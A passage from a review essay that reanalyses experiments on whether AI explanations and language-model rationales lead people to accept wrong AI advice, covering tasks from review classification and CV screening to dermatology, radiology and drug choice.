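Bansal and colleagues based the adaptive version on a pilot study that used beer reviews and a simpler AI. In the pilot, top-answer reasons helped a little when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong. Top-two reasons did less harm when the AI was wrong, presumably because they made people consider the alternative, but people did slightly better overall with top-answer reasons. To try to get the benefits of both, the adaptive version gave reasons for the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low, since AI systems make more mistakes then. Bansal and colleagues set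 the threshold at the AI's median confidence, about 89%, so that half of the reviews came with each kind of explanation.

On both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors fell below the confidence threshold. As intended, people who saw adaptive reasons agreed with the AI less often on those low-confidence answers than people who saw only top-answer reasons. But they were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw any other type of explanation or confidence scores alone.

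According to Bansal and colleagues, people still faced two difficulties, spotting the AI's high-confidence mistakes and solving the problem themselves when its confidence was low. High-confidence mistakes cannot have mattered much on the reviews, because only one of the 25 high-confidence answers was wrong.

Most of the trouble must have come from the low-confidence answers, even though the AI was right on 18 of those 25 reviews. If the second set of highlights makes a person ten percentage points less likely to accept each of those answers, she will on average catch 0.7 more errors and reject 1.8 more right answers. To break even, the highlights would have to reduce acceptance of wrong answers by more than two and a half times as many points as acceptance of right ones, which general wariness cannot do. Breaking even is harder still on the admission test, because someone who rejects a wrong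 answer has three others to choose from.

Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases chosen by a researcher did not significantly change accuracy in the adaptive version. But on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the adaptive version with the researcher's phrases said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores.

These experiments used crowd workers and short texts. In the review experiments, the explanations were highlights made by software, which few products would now offer as an explanation. Three later groups of researchers tested other tasks, and two of them used rationales written by a language model.

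### Rationales of varying persuasiveness

If explanations raise acceptance by persuading people, more persuasive ones might raise it further. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people recruited online. Half used a table of 12 facts, such as study time and the parents' education, to predict whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. The other half used census data to predict whether a person earned more than a given amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already dated when the study appeared. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw a rationale, which GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

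To make people read the rationales, the researchers displayed the text word by word, as a chatbot does, and let participants answer only when it was complete. Each person made six practice predictions and then 20 more, and learnt each time whether the answer was right.

Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive rationales would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but the results supported neither. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral rationales than with the prediction alone. The increase with persuasive rationales fell just short of significance, and reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. The extreme rationales contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. They also slowed people down, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. Accuracy did not differ detectably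 between the four groups.

Marusich and colleagues then separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every group, but the gap was clearest without rationales. They report that reliance on wrong predictions rose "as much as, and in some cases more than" reliance on right ones. They give both rates only in a chart and report no statistical test of whether the two rises differed. They also had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance.

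The lack of a change in accuracy is compatible with explanations raising acceptance of wrong predictions as much as right ones, or more. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time. If acceptance of right and wrong predictions both rose by five percentage points, accuracy would rise by only two points, which could easily go undetected with 80 people in each group. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, acceptance of wrong predictions would have to rise by 2.3 times as many points as acceptance of right ones.

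A prediction counted as wrong if it disagreed with the record of what the person earned or whether the student passed. This standard is objective but harsh on the participants, because some students with every advantage fail, and nobody could have predicted that from the table. Following the AI in such a case is a mistake only in hindsight. A sensible person would therefore accept some wrong predictions on this task, whatever explanation based on the same 12 facts she saw.

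Persuasive rationales may also have made people less likely to outperform the AI. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral rationale were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either of the more persuasive styles. This difference could be due to chance. Marusich and colleagues compared the rationales with those of newer models and do not expect the results to differ much, but they have not tested newer rationales on people.

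### Switching to the AI's answer on car prices

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, June 2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was priced above or below $15,000. The study used a two-step design. All participants saw an AI's classification, and 102 of them also saw which features of the car had pushed the AI towards its answer.

The AI had been right 98% of the time in earlier tests, which left too few errors to study. The researchers therefore altered some of its inputs to cause errors that people could be expected to recognise, and set its accuracy in the experiment at 50%. Participants got no feedback, so they had no direct way to find out that half of the advice was wrong.

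An answer was wrong if it didn't match the car's actual price category. Matschak and colleagues found that, over the 12 cars, participants switched from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one an average of 1.0 times, and from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one an average of 0.6 times. More than half never switched to a wrong answer, and 62% never switched to a right one.

These are counts, not acceptance rates. Participants could make a harmful switch only if their first answer was right. If their first answers were right more than half of the time, they had more opportunities to make harmful switches than helpful ones, which alone could explain the higher average.

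Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can increase harmful switches by making the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the outcome. Their evidence comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after the 12 cars. Participants who had seen explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. Once the statistical model controlled for trust and responsibility, transparency was associated with *fewer* switches to wrong answers.

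According to the paper, comparable effects did not appear for switches to right answers. This is true of the separate routes through trust and responsibility, none of which was significant. But with all the routes added together, the association between transparency and switching was 0.173 for wrong answers and 0.174 for right ones. By these figures, people who found the AI more transparent were more willing to switch to its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

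It is also unclear whether trust led people to switch answers or switching led them to trust the AI, because the researchers assigned explanations at random but could not assign trust. Someone who has just changed her answer several times on the AI's advice may want to make sense of what she did, and so say afterwards that the AI seemed competent.

Comparing people who saw explanations with people who did not avoids this problem, but the differences were small. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching was 0.105 for wrong answers and 0.039 for right ones. Based on the published averages and spreads, that is about 0.29 more harmful switches and 0.08 more helpful ones per person over 12 cars. The rise was larger for wrong answers, but neither correlation reaches the roughly 0.14 needed for statistical significance in a sample of 200, so explanations may have had no effect on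 either kind of switch.

### Proposals without an answer key

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, studied how people judge innovation proposals, whose quality can't be looked up like a car price or a school result. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with social aims, and asked 228 people, including 72 experts connected with the platform, to screen 48 real submissions to a global health challenge. The screeners decided whether each proposal was good enough for the next round, using objective criteria about measurable facts and subjective criteria that call for personal judgment. Each screener worked in two of three conditions, chosen at random: without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from the language model GPT-4, or with the same recommendations and a written rationale.

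Screeners with AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. GPT-4's rationales made no detectable difference when it recommended a pass, or when it recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria. When it recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 points more often. Experts were affected as much as other screeners. These figures show how often people followed the AI, whether or not it was right.

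The researchers have since changed their account of decision quality. Their 2025 conference abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, covers 3,002 decisions and reports that screeners did better with AI than without it, whether or not the AI gave rationales. Rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions over bare recommendations. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the 2026 version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Rationales also led screeners to reject substantially more proposals that a panel of experts would have advanced.

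The results of the two versions are closer than they seem. In the 2025 version, rationales added nothing to the benefit of AI advice, and in the 2026 version they appear to have removed it. But two groups do not necessarily differ from each other just because only one of them improved significantly on the control group. Both versions have the same number of evaluators and the same source of proposals, so the stronger conclusion probably comes from a change in the analysis or in how the researchers defined a good decision.

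Lane and colleagues have also become more pessimistic about human oversight. In the earlier paper, they used mouse-tracking data to show that screeners who engaged more with GPT-4's objective reasons for failing a proposal overrode the model more often, especially when they had a rationale. The researchers took this as a sign of closer scrutiny. According to Wright, the 2026 version concludes that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which people correctly reject bad advice. Both could be true if only a minority of screeners examined the rationales closely.

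Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology company's summary of the 2026 version, gives more detail about the errors. A panel of four experts supplied the benchmark. With rationales, screeners rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced, but they also advanced fewer that the panel would have rejected. They therefore followed more of GPT-4's rejections, both right and wrong, as would be expected if rationales mainly persuade. Neither the 2025 abstract nor the two accounts of the 2026 version gives acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations, so the sizes of the two increases cannot be compared. Okoone reports that overall agreement with the AI was roughly 75% with or without rationales, which suggests that any extra compliance was concentrated in the rejections.

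All of these error figures depend on the panel's judgment. A rejection counts as "wrong" if the four experts disagreed with it, and nobody knows whether the rejected project would have succeeded. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* acknowledges that the quality of a creative idea is often hard to judge even after someone has put it into practice.

Random mistakes by the panel would make unequal effects look more equal. Suppose that GPT-4 is right about half of the proposals and that the panel misjudges a fifth of them at random. If rationales raise acceptance of truly wrong recommendations by ten points and leave acceptance of right ones unchanged, the measured rise will be eight points for recommendations the panel labels wrong and two points for those it labels right, because a fifth of each group belongs in the other.

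A consistent difference in standards between the panel and GPT-4 could bias the results in either direction. If the panel is more generous, screeners who are persuaded by a rationale to apply GPT-4's stricter standard will reject more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The study will count these rejections as errors even if the stricter standard was better. If the panel is too strict, some harmful rejections will count as correct. The 12-point effect of rationales appeared on the subjective criteria, where expert judgments are least suitable as an answer key. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that rationales made screeners more compliant than that rationales made their decisions worse.

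## Experiments in which explanations helped or made no difference

In the book-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations did not make people accept more wrong answers. Other researchers have also found explanations that helped or made no detectable difference, with participants ranging from students to intensive-care doctors. Some of these results are evidence that explanations do not always increase reliance on wrong answers, but several come from experiments that could not have detected an increase.

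### Explanations that covered every option

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also used the law-school admission test but got a different result from Bansal and colleagues. They gave 80 university students ten difficult logical-reasoning questions, each with four possible answers and a prediction from ChatGPT-5. They chose six questions that ChatGPT-5 answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly. One group of 20 students saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, its stated probability for each answer, or an expert-written explanation from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

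| | Right predictions followed | Recovery from wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. This may not be complementary performance, because no group answered the questions without AI, and the students might have done just as well alone.

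The explanations were closer to a comparison of the four answers than to a case for one of them. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for its confidence in each answer and for one or two sentences describing the answer and how it related to the argument. They showed students the text unedited. When the AI wrongly predicted B and the right answer was D, a student could still read how D related to the argument. The experiment can't show whether students would have done as well with only the sentences about the predicted answer.

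"Recovery" counts the cases in which a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one. It does not measure how often students accepted the AI's wrong answers, because with four options a student could also reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. Each group made 80 judgments of wrong predictions. Students who saw only the prediction recovered in 22 of these, and those who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations recovered in 38. Suppose the first group accepted the AI's wrong answer 30 times and chose a different wrong answer 28 times, while the second group accepted it 40 times and chose a different wrong answer twice. Explanations would then have raised both recovery and overreliance. The counts of wrong answers in this example are invented, but they are consistent with the published rates. The students who saw only the prediction must have been fairly ready to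 reject the AI's answers, since they rejected more than a third of its correct ones.

The study is therefore good evidence that some explanations help people reach the right answer when the AI is wrong, and weaker evidence that they reduce acceptance of wrong answers. It is also small. All the wrong predictions came from the same four questions, so one or two unusually helpful explanations could have produced much of the gain. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, probably a copying error, so it is unclear whether the difference in recovery was statistically significant.

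### Words and shapes

The same researchers found no such benefit on RAVEN puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 100 students each attempted ten puzzles, each with eight possible answers. Those working alone were right 24.6% of the time. Those with AI help were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, with no significant differences between the kinds of help. Language-model explanations had the lowest recovery (16.2%), and probabilities had the highest (37.5%).

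The differences in recovery were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and they may not be due to the form of help. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. To keep both systems at 60% accuracy, the researchers selected the ten puzzles separately for each condition.

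Another experiment better isolated the effect of the explanation. Twenty-seven students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy, and people who have already answered a puzzle twice may be reluctant to change their minds.

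Cohen and colleagues suggest that recovery was high on one task and low on the other because of the tasks themselves. A written explanation of a verbal argument uses the same medium as the argument, whereas a reader has to translate a written explanation of a shape puzzle back into shapes. This is plausible, but the explanations also differed in content, and either difference could explain the result. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the choice it thought best, which yields a one-sided explanation. For the law-school questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 about every option. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the task from the effects of the model and the type of explanation.

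### Screening job applicants

The most informative null result comes from *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024). Participants acted as recruiters for a car company and judged whether applicants for head of quality management met a list of criteria. Each participant read 16 CVs, and a supposed AI system gave correct advice on 12 of them. Three of the experiments tested explanations, on 791 students, of whom 517 received AI advice.

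In the first two experiments, the explanation was a heatmap that shaded the words in the CV according to their importance to the AI's recommendation. In the third, it was a chart with a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant fully met it and red otherwise. Cecil and colleagues hoped that the charts would expose mistakes, because the AI should not recommend rejecting an applicant whose bars are all green.

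Explanations did not significantly change how people responded to correct or incorrect advice in any of the three experiments, although the advice clearly influenced them. In the first heatmap experiment, people who received advice were right on 78% of the CVs when the advice was correct and 61% when it was incorrect, compared with 71% for people who had no advice. Since there were only two possible answers, the people who received advice accepted 78% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice.

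A null result can reflect too little data, but combining the three experiments narrows the range of plausible effects. A rough pooling of the published regression estimates puts the odds of rejecting wrong advice about 7% higher with explanations than without, with a plausible range from 12% lower to 30% higher. Explanations did not help many people reject wrong advice, but even at the unfavourable end of that range, they would have raised acceptance of it by only about three percentage points.

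The second heatmap experiment is a less clear case than the others. It removed the one-minute limit on reading each CV, and Cecil and colleagues concluded that heatmaps without time pressure increased reliance on correct advice only. In their regression estimates, however, the odds of accepting right advice rose by about a fifth and the odds of accepting wrong advice by about a third, as would be expected if heatmaps made advice more persuasive whether or not it was right. But only 95 people in this experiment received advice, and the rise for wrong advice was far from statistically significant.

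The charts made people more confident when the advice was wrong, but not when it was right. Cecil and colleagues suggest that participants had spotted the errors and felt surer about overruling the advice. However, people with charts did not overrule wrong advice significantly more often, so some may just have been more confident in their mistakes.

Cecil and colleagues think the heatmaps may have failed to persuade participants because they were too demanding to use. Some participants did find them overwhelming, but that does not explain why the much simpler charts had no effect either. Perhaps neither had an effect because participants had a list of criteria and the CV in front of them, and could decide without studying the AI's reasons. LIME's highlights also offered little argument, yet they increased agreement with wrong answers on the beer reviews, where people had no checklist.

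### When there is no right dose, or no wrong advice

Doctors prescribing drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, rarely have a set of right answers to follow. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients each. For some patients the doctors saw a dose suggested by an AI, and for others they also saw which of the patient's measurements had most influenced the suggestion.

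The suggestion alone moved the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors prescribed without it, and the suggestion with an explanation moved it by 85. For the vasopressor, the shift was the same with and without an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors may already have trusted the bare suggestion as much as they were willing to, or that the explanations were too basic to persuade anyone. Several doctors said the measurements listed did not seem physiologically plausible. On average, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about two out of five, and those who rated them higher did not follow the suggestions more closely.

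This is evidence that explanations don't always make experts more likely to follow AI advice. It is only weak evidence about whether explanations helped doctors tell good suggestions from bad ones, because there is no agreed best dose for these patients. The average shift might have stayed the same even if explanations had led doctors to follow good suggestions more and bad ones less.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 223 physicians reviewed chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, attributed either to an AI or to a human radiologist. On half of the images, arrows pointed to the area that the diagnosis was based on. The arrows improved the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

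All of the advice in Gaube and colleagues' study was correct. The study asked physicians whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis and counted agreement as accuracy, so a physician who agreed every time without opening an image would have scored 100%. Arrows could raise this score by helping physicians see the disease or merely by making the diagnosis look authoritative. The second effect would also raise acceptance of wrong diagnoses, which the study did not measure.

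Gaube and colleagues deliberately gave only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal case and worried that an obvious error among only eight X-rays would lead participants to dismiss the advisor. They also warn that their participants would probably have followed wrong advice, as physicians had in an earlier study with the same images. It is unknown whether arrows would have made them more or less likely to do so.

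### Lay people and physicians

People with relevant training should be better able to notice when an explanation doesn't fit the case. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, is the largest recent study of this idea. It includes separate experiments on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians.

The lay people looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI system was right about ten of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images. AI help of any kind raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

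| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations raised lay people's acceptance of right answers by 4.8 percentage points and of wrong answers by 6.5. This supports the view that explanations persuade people even when the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy still improved because the AI was usually right. If both increases stayed the same, explanations would reduce accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Written explanations also weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does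 it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), they often made people more confident in the wrong answer.

The physicians had a harder task, typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 points on average. Digital Health Insights reports gains of 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written explanations, but the difference was not significant. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* therefore has too little evidence for treating the prediction alone as the better option for clinicians. Written explanations brought the physicians' confidence more into line with whether they were right, but had the opposite effect on lay people.

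Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient, since they benefited from AI help whether or not the AI was right. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* goes further, saying that incorrect assistance did not trip them up. But the physicians started at 11.5% accuracy, so they could lose at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay people started at about 70%. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have shown no loss of accuracy, although she had followed bad advice.

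The physicians also seem to have been cautious about good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about 33%, so they put the AI's right answer first in at most 42% of the cases where it had one. Some of their resistance to wrong answers may reflect a general reluctance to accept the AI's suggestions rather than an ability to tell right ones from wrong ones.

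Both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is more careful on this point and describes the persuasive effect as weakening with clinical training but not disappearing. Xu and colleagues caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable. To compare levels of training on the same cases, they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students.

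Another experiment better supports the idea that experts can resist wrong AI advice, at least with some explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the model's standard, much shorter output. They accepted about 30% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 25% to 31% for the standard output, depending on whether the model's accompanying reasoning was correct. Step-by-step explanations thus did not noticeably increase overreliance, but it apparently did increase in a third group, who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in seven of the 20 cases, and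 these radiologists accepted it 63% to 80% of the time, again depending on the accompanying reasoning.

Step-by-step explanations did not noticeably reduce overreliance either. This casts doubt on Spitzer and colleagues' proposal that radiologists became more accurate by using the reasoning to catch errors. Part of the gain came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%. The explanations had no significant effect when the researchers looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and reasoning were equally good or bad in every format, though this left fewer cases in which the advice could matter. The advantage of step-by-step explanations remained in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and reasoning were correct.

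Other evidence suggests that expertise does not protect people from bad advice in general. In two of the experiments by Cecil and colleagues, which did not involve explanations, human resources workers accepted 44% of wrong advice and students 42%, though the workers had only about three years' experience on average. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) states in its title a less comforting conclusion about physicians than Xu and colleagues reach.

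### Ceilings and sample sizes

Ceiling effects can explain some of the missing benefits. In the X-ray study, radiologists who saw arrows on advice labelled as coming from an AI agreed with 94.6% of the correct diagnoses, and Gaube and colleagues think a real benefit may have been too small to show at that level. Spitzer's radiologists already accepted most of the right diagnoses without long explanations. But people who already accept nearly all right answers can still accept more wrong ones, as happened with the beer reviews, so a ceiling cannot explain why explanations failed to increase overreliance. The CV experiments had no such ceiling, since people accepted about 78% of right advice and 39% of wrong advice.

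Small samples are a more serious problem, particularly because overreliance can only occur when the AI is wrong. The next table gives approximate numbers for each group that saw a particular kind of help, assuming equal groups where the papers don't report group sizes.

| Task | People per group | Wrong answers per person | Judgments of wrong answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school questions | 20 | 4 | 80 |
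| Shape puzzles (100 students) | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| CVs, heatmaps, one-minute limit | 107 | 4 | 430 |
| CVs, heatmaps, no time limit | 48 | 4 | 190 |
| CVs, charts | 104 | 4 | 420 |
| Skin images, lay people | 156 | 2 | 310 |
| Skin conditions, physicians | 38 | 2 to 3 | 95 |
| Radiology cases | 25 | 4 to 7 | 100 to 175 |

With 80 judgments in each group, two acceptance rates near 50% have to differ by about 15 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. With 420 in each group, they have to differ by about seven points. Both figures are too low, because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. The extra 6.5 points of harm that written explanations did to lay people would almost certainly have gone unnoticed in an experiment the size of the one on physicians.

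Small samples could therefore explain why written explanations did not detectably increase overreliance in the shape puzzles or among the primary care physicians, but they do not explain the CV experiments well when those are taken together. The CV experiments remain the best evidence that some explanations leave overreliance almost unchanged, at least for heatmaps and charts in a task with explicit criteria. The most favourable result for written explanations came from law-school questions, where the text discussed the right answer even when the AI had chosen a wrong one.

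## Why reasons make people accept an answer

Most experiments on explanations record only what people decide, so they don't show why reasons sometimes make people accept more answers. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) got closer to the cause in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* by asking 257 medical students, before and after they saw an AI's advice, how likely they thought each possible answer was.

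### Beliefs before and after the advice

Each student worked through 15 cases from a bank of exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. In one case, students considered five drugs for lowering the blood lipids of a 68-year-old man who had once had a heart attack. Each student divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, predicted how much more certain the AI's advice would make her, then saw the advice and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded students for stating what they really believed.

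The advice came from GPT-4o, which answered 73.4% of the questions in the bank correctly. The students averaged 61.7% on a short test beforehand. About half of them, chosen at random, also saw GPT-4o's reasons. The man with the heart attack had far too high a level of triglycerides, which the drug fenofibrate lowers especially well. GPT-4o's explanation went through his blood results, put him in the very-high-risk category and gave reasons for choosing a statin instead.

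| Average probability on the right answer | Without explanations | With explanations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The figures that Khanna and colleagues call accuracy are the average probability students assigned to the right drug, not the share of students who chose it. The fall of 4.9 points is therefore not the same as a rise in acceptance of wrong answers. A more direct measure of that acceptance is how much students changed the probability they assigned to the AI's recommended drug when the AI was wrong. The average change was 48 points without an explanation and 56 points with one.

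The same measure casts doubt on the gain. When the AI was right, students who saw explanations gave the right drug a final probability 6.3 points higher than students who didn't, but their probability had changed by only 2.3 points more. They may have started closer to the right answer. Or, because half of the students saw the AI's advice as percentages, some students without explanations may have started at 100% and come down to the 70% that the AI stated.

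Taken at face value, the two effects add up to a modest benefit, because the AI was right in 73% of cases:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The gain and the loss cancel when the AI's accuracy *a* is about 44% (*a* × 6.3 = (1 − *a*) × 4.9, so *a* = 4.9 / 11.2). Below that, explanations would do net harm. This assumes both effects stay the same whatever the AI's accuracy, which is doubtful, because students who knew an AI was usually wrong would presumably give its reasons less weight. It also assumes all errors are equally serious. With the 73% AI, explanations would do net harm if a point lost when the AI is wrong mattered more than about 3.5 times as much as a point gained when it is right.

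### Reasons as extra weight

Khanna and colleagues explain the pattern with a small change to Bayes' rule. Suppose a student gives 30% to the drug that the AI then recommends. If the AI is right 73% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four drugs, it recommends any particular wrong drug 6.75% of the time. The student's probability should then rise to

(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) ≈ 82%.

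In their model, an explanation multiplies the weight on the recommended drug by exp(*λq*). Here *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and *λ* is how susceptible the student is to good explanations. If either is zero, the multiplier is 1 and nothing changes. If the multiplier is 1.5, the probability becomes

(0.30 × 0.73 × 1.5) / (0.30 × 0.73 × 1.5 + 0.70 × 0.0675) ≈ 87%.

The student now behaves as if the AI were right about 80% of the time. The extra five points come from the other four drugs. If one of those was the right drug and she first gave it a 40% chance, the recommendation alone would cut that to 10%, and adding the explanation would cut it to 7%. The same multiplier applies whether the AI is right or wrong, so it helps her in the first case and harms her in the second.

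A single multiplier comes close to reproducing both results. A multiplier of 2 would raise 87.4% to about 93%, and the actual figure was 93.7%. If students who got wrong advice put about 70% on the AI's drug, it would also lower 14.3% to about 8%, and the actual figure was 9.4%. This check is rough, because the 70% is a guess and averages over many students do not follow the formula exactly. But it shows that the gain and the loss could both come from students giving every explained recommendation the same extra weight.

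The model depends on the assumption that reasons for wrong answers seem as good, on average, as reasons for right ones. Khanna and colleagues argue that language models write equally fluently in both cases, but nobody in the experiment rated the explanations. The results are evidence that explanations gave the AI's answers more weight with students, but they do not establish that the students' impression of the explanations' quality was the cause.

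The formula can also be used in reverse to find how accurate the AI would have to be to justify a given change of mind. The paper's example of this contains a calculation error. A student moves from 30% to 85%, and the paper concludes that she treats the AI as 85% accurate, which is 12 points too high. The formula actually gives about 77%, which is four points too high.

| Average implied accuracy of the AI | Without explanations | With explanations |
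|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Khanna and colleagues count anything above 73% as overreliance, which is too strict. They told the students only that the AI's accuracy was above 70%, and a student who can see that a recommendation fits the patient has good reason to trust it more than the AI's average accuracy would justify.

Explanations raised implied accuracy by similar amounts for right and wrong advice, so the gap between the two stayed at eight or nine points. By this measure, students became more willing to follow the AI but remained about as good at judging when to follow it. Khanna and colleagues, however, conclude that explanations impaired students' discernment, because explanations increased the size of belief changes nearly three times as much after wrong advice as after right advice. But wrong advice contradicts a student's first answer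 more often, so her beliefs can shift further when she gives more weight to the drug the AI recommends. Explanations could therefore produce this pattern even if they were equally persuasive for right and wrong advice.

Explanations also raised students' final certainty, from 0.89 to 0.92 when the AI was right and from 0.84 to 0.89 when it was wrong. The scale runs from 0.2 (20% on each drug) to 1 (100% on one).

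### Which students moved

Explanations mattered most when the student and the AI disagreed. Students whose first choice was right still assigned it an average of 35.7% after wrong advice without reasons, but only 21.3% after wrong advice with reasons. Students whose first choice was wrong assigned the right drug 74.6% after right advice without reasons and 88.4% after right advice with reasons. When the student and the AI were both right from the start, explanations made almost no difference.

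Khanna and colleagues also split the students in half by competence (how accurate their first answers were) and, separately, by confidence (how concentrated their first probabilities were). The last column of the table combines the first two columns for an AI that is right 73% of the time.

| Effect of explanations (points) | AI right | AI wrong | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
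| More competent, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less competent, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less competent, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

The paper calls the unsure but competent students "humble experts" and concludes that explanations reward unjustified confidence over sound judgment. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The analysis was exploratory, and in the regression, wrong explanations did not harm competent students significantly more than others. Competent, unsure students also had more room to do worse, because they put 22.4% on the right drug when the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, compared with 8.6% for confident students of lower competence. The best-supported result is that confident students gained more from explanations when the AI was right.

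In a study by Khanna and colleagues, half of the students saw one drug recommended by an AI, and the other half saw its top two with a percentage for each, such as 70% and 30%. The researchers expected the percentages to make students more cautious, but wrong explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points among students who saw percentages and by only 3.1 points among the others. They suggest that a persuasive explanation makes students falsely certain of an answer even when the AI's percentages show that it is uncertain.

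But the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be chance. When the AI was wrong, students without explanations put 18.2% probability on the right drug if they saw percentages and 10.4% if they saw a single recommendation. Explanations cut both figures by roughly a third, to 11.6% and 7.3%. One reason students who saw percentages still did better may be that the percentages came with a second drug, which was sometimes the right one. The implied accuracies support the paper's interpretation somewhat more. For wrong advice, explanations raised implied accuracy by eight points among students who saw percentages and not at all among the rest, although that contrast was significant only at the 10% level.

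### Withholding explanations

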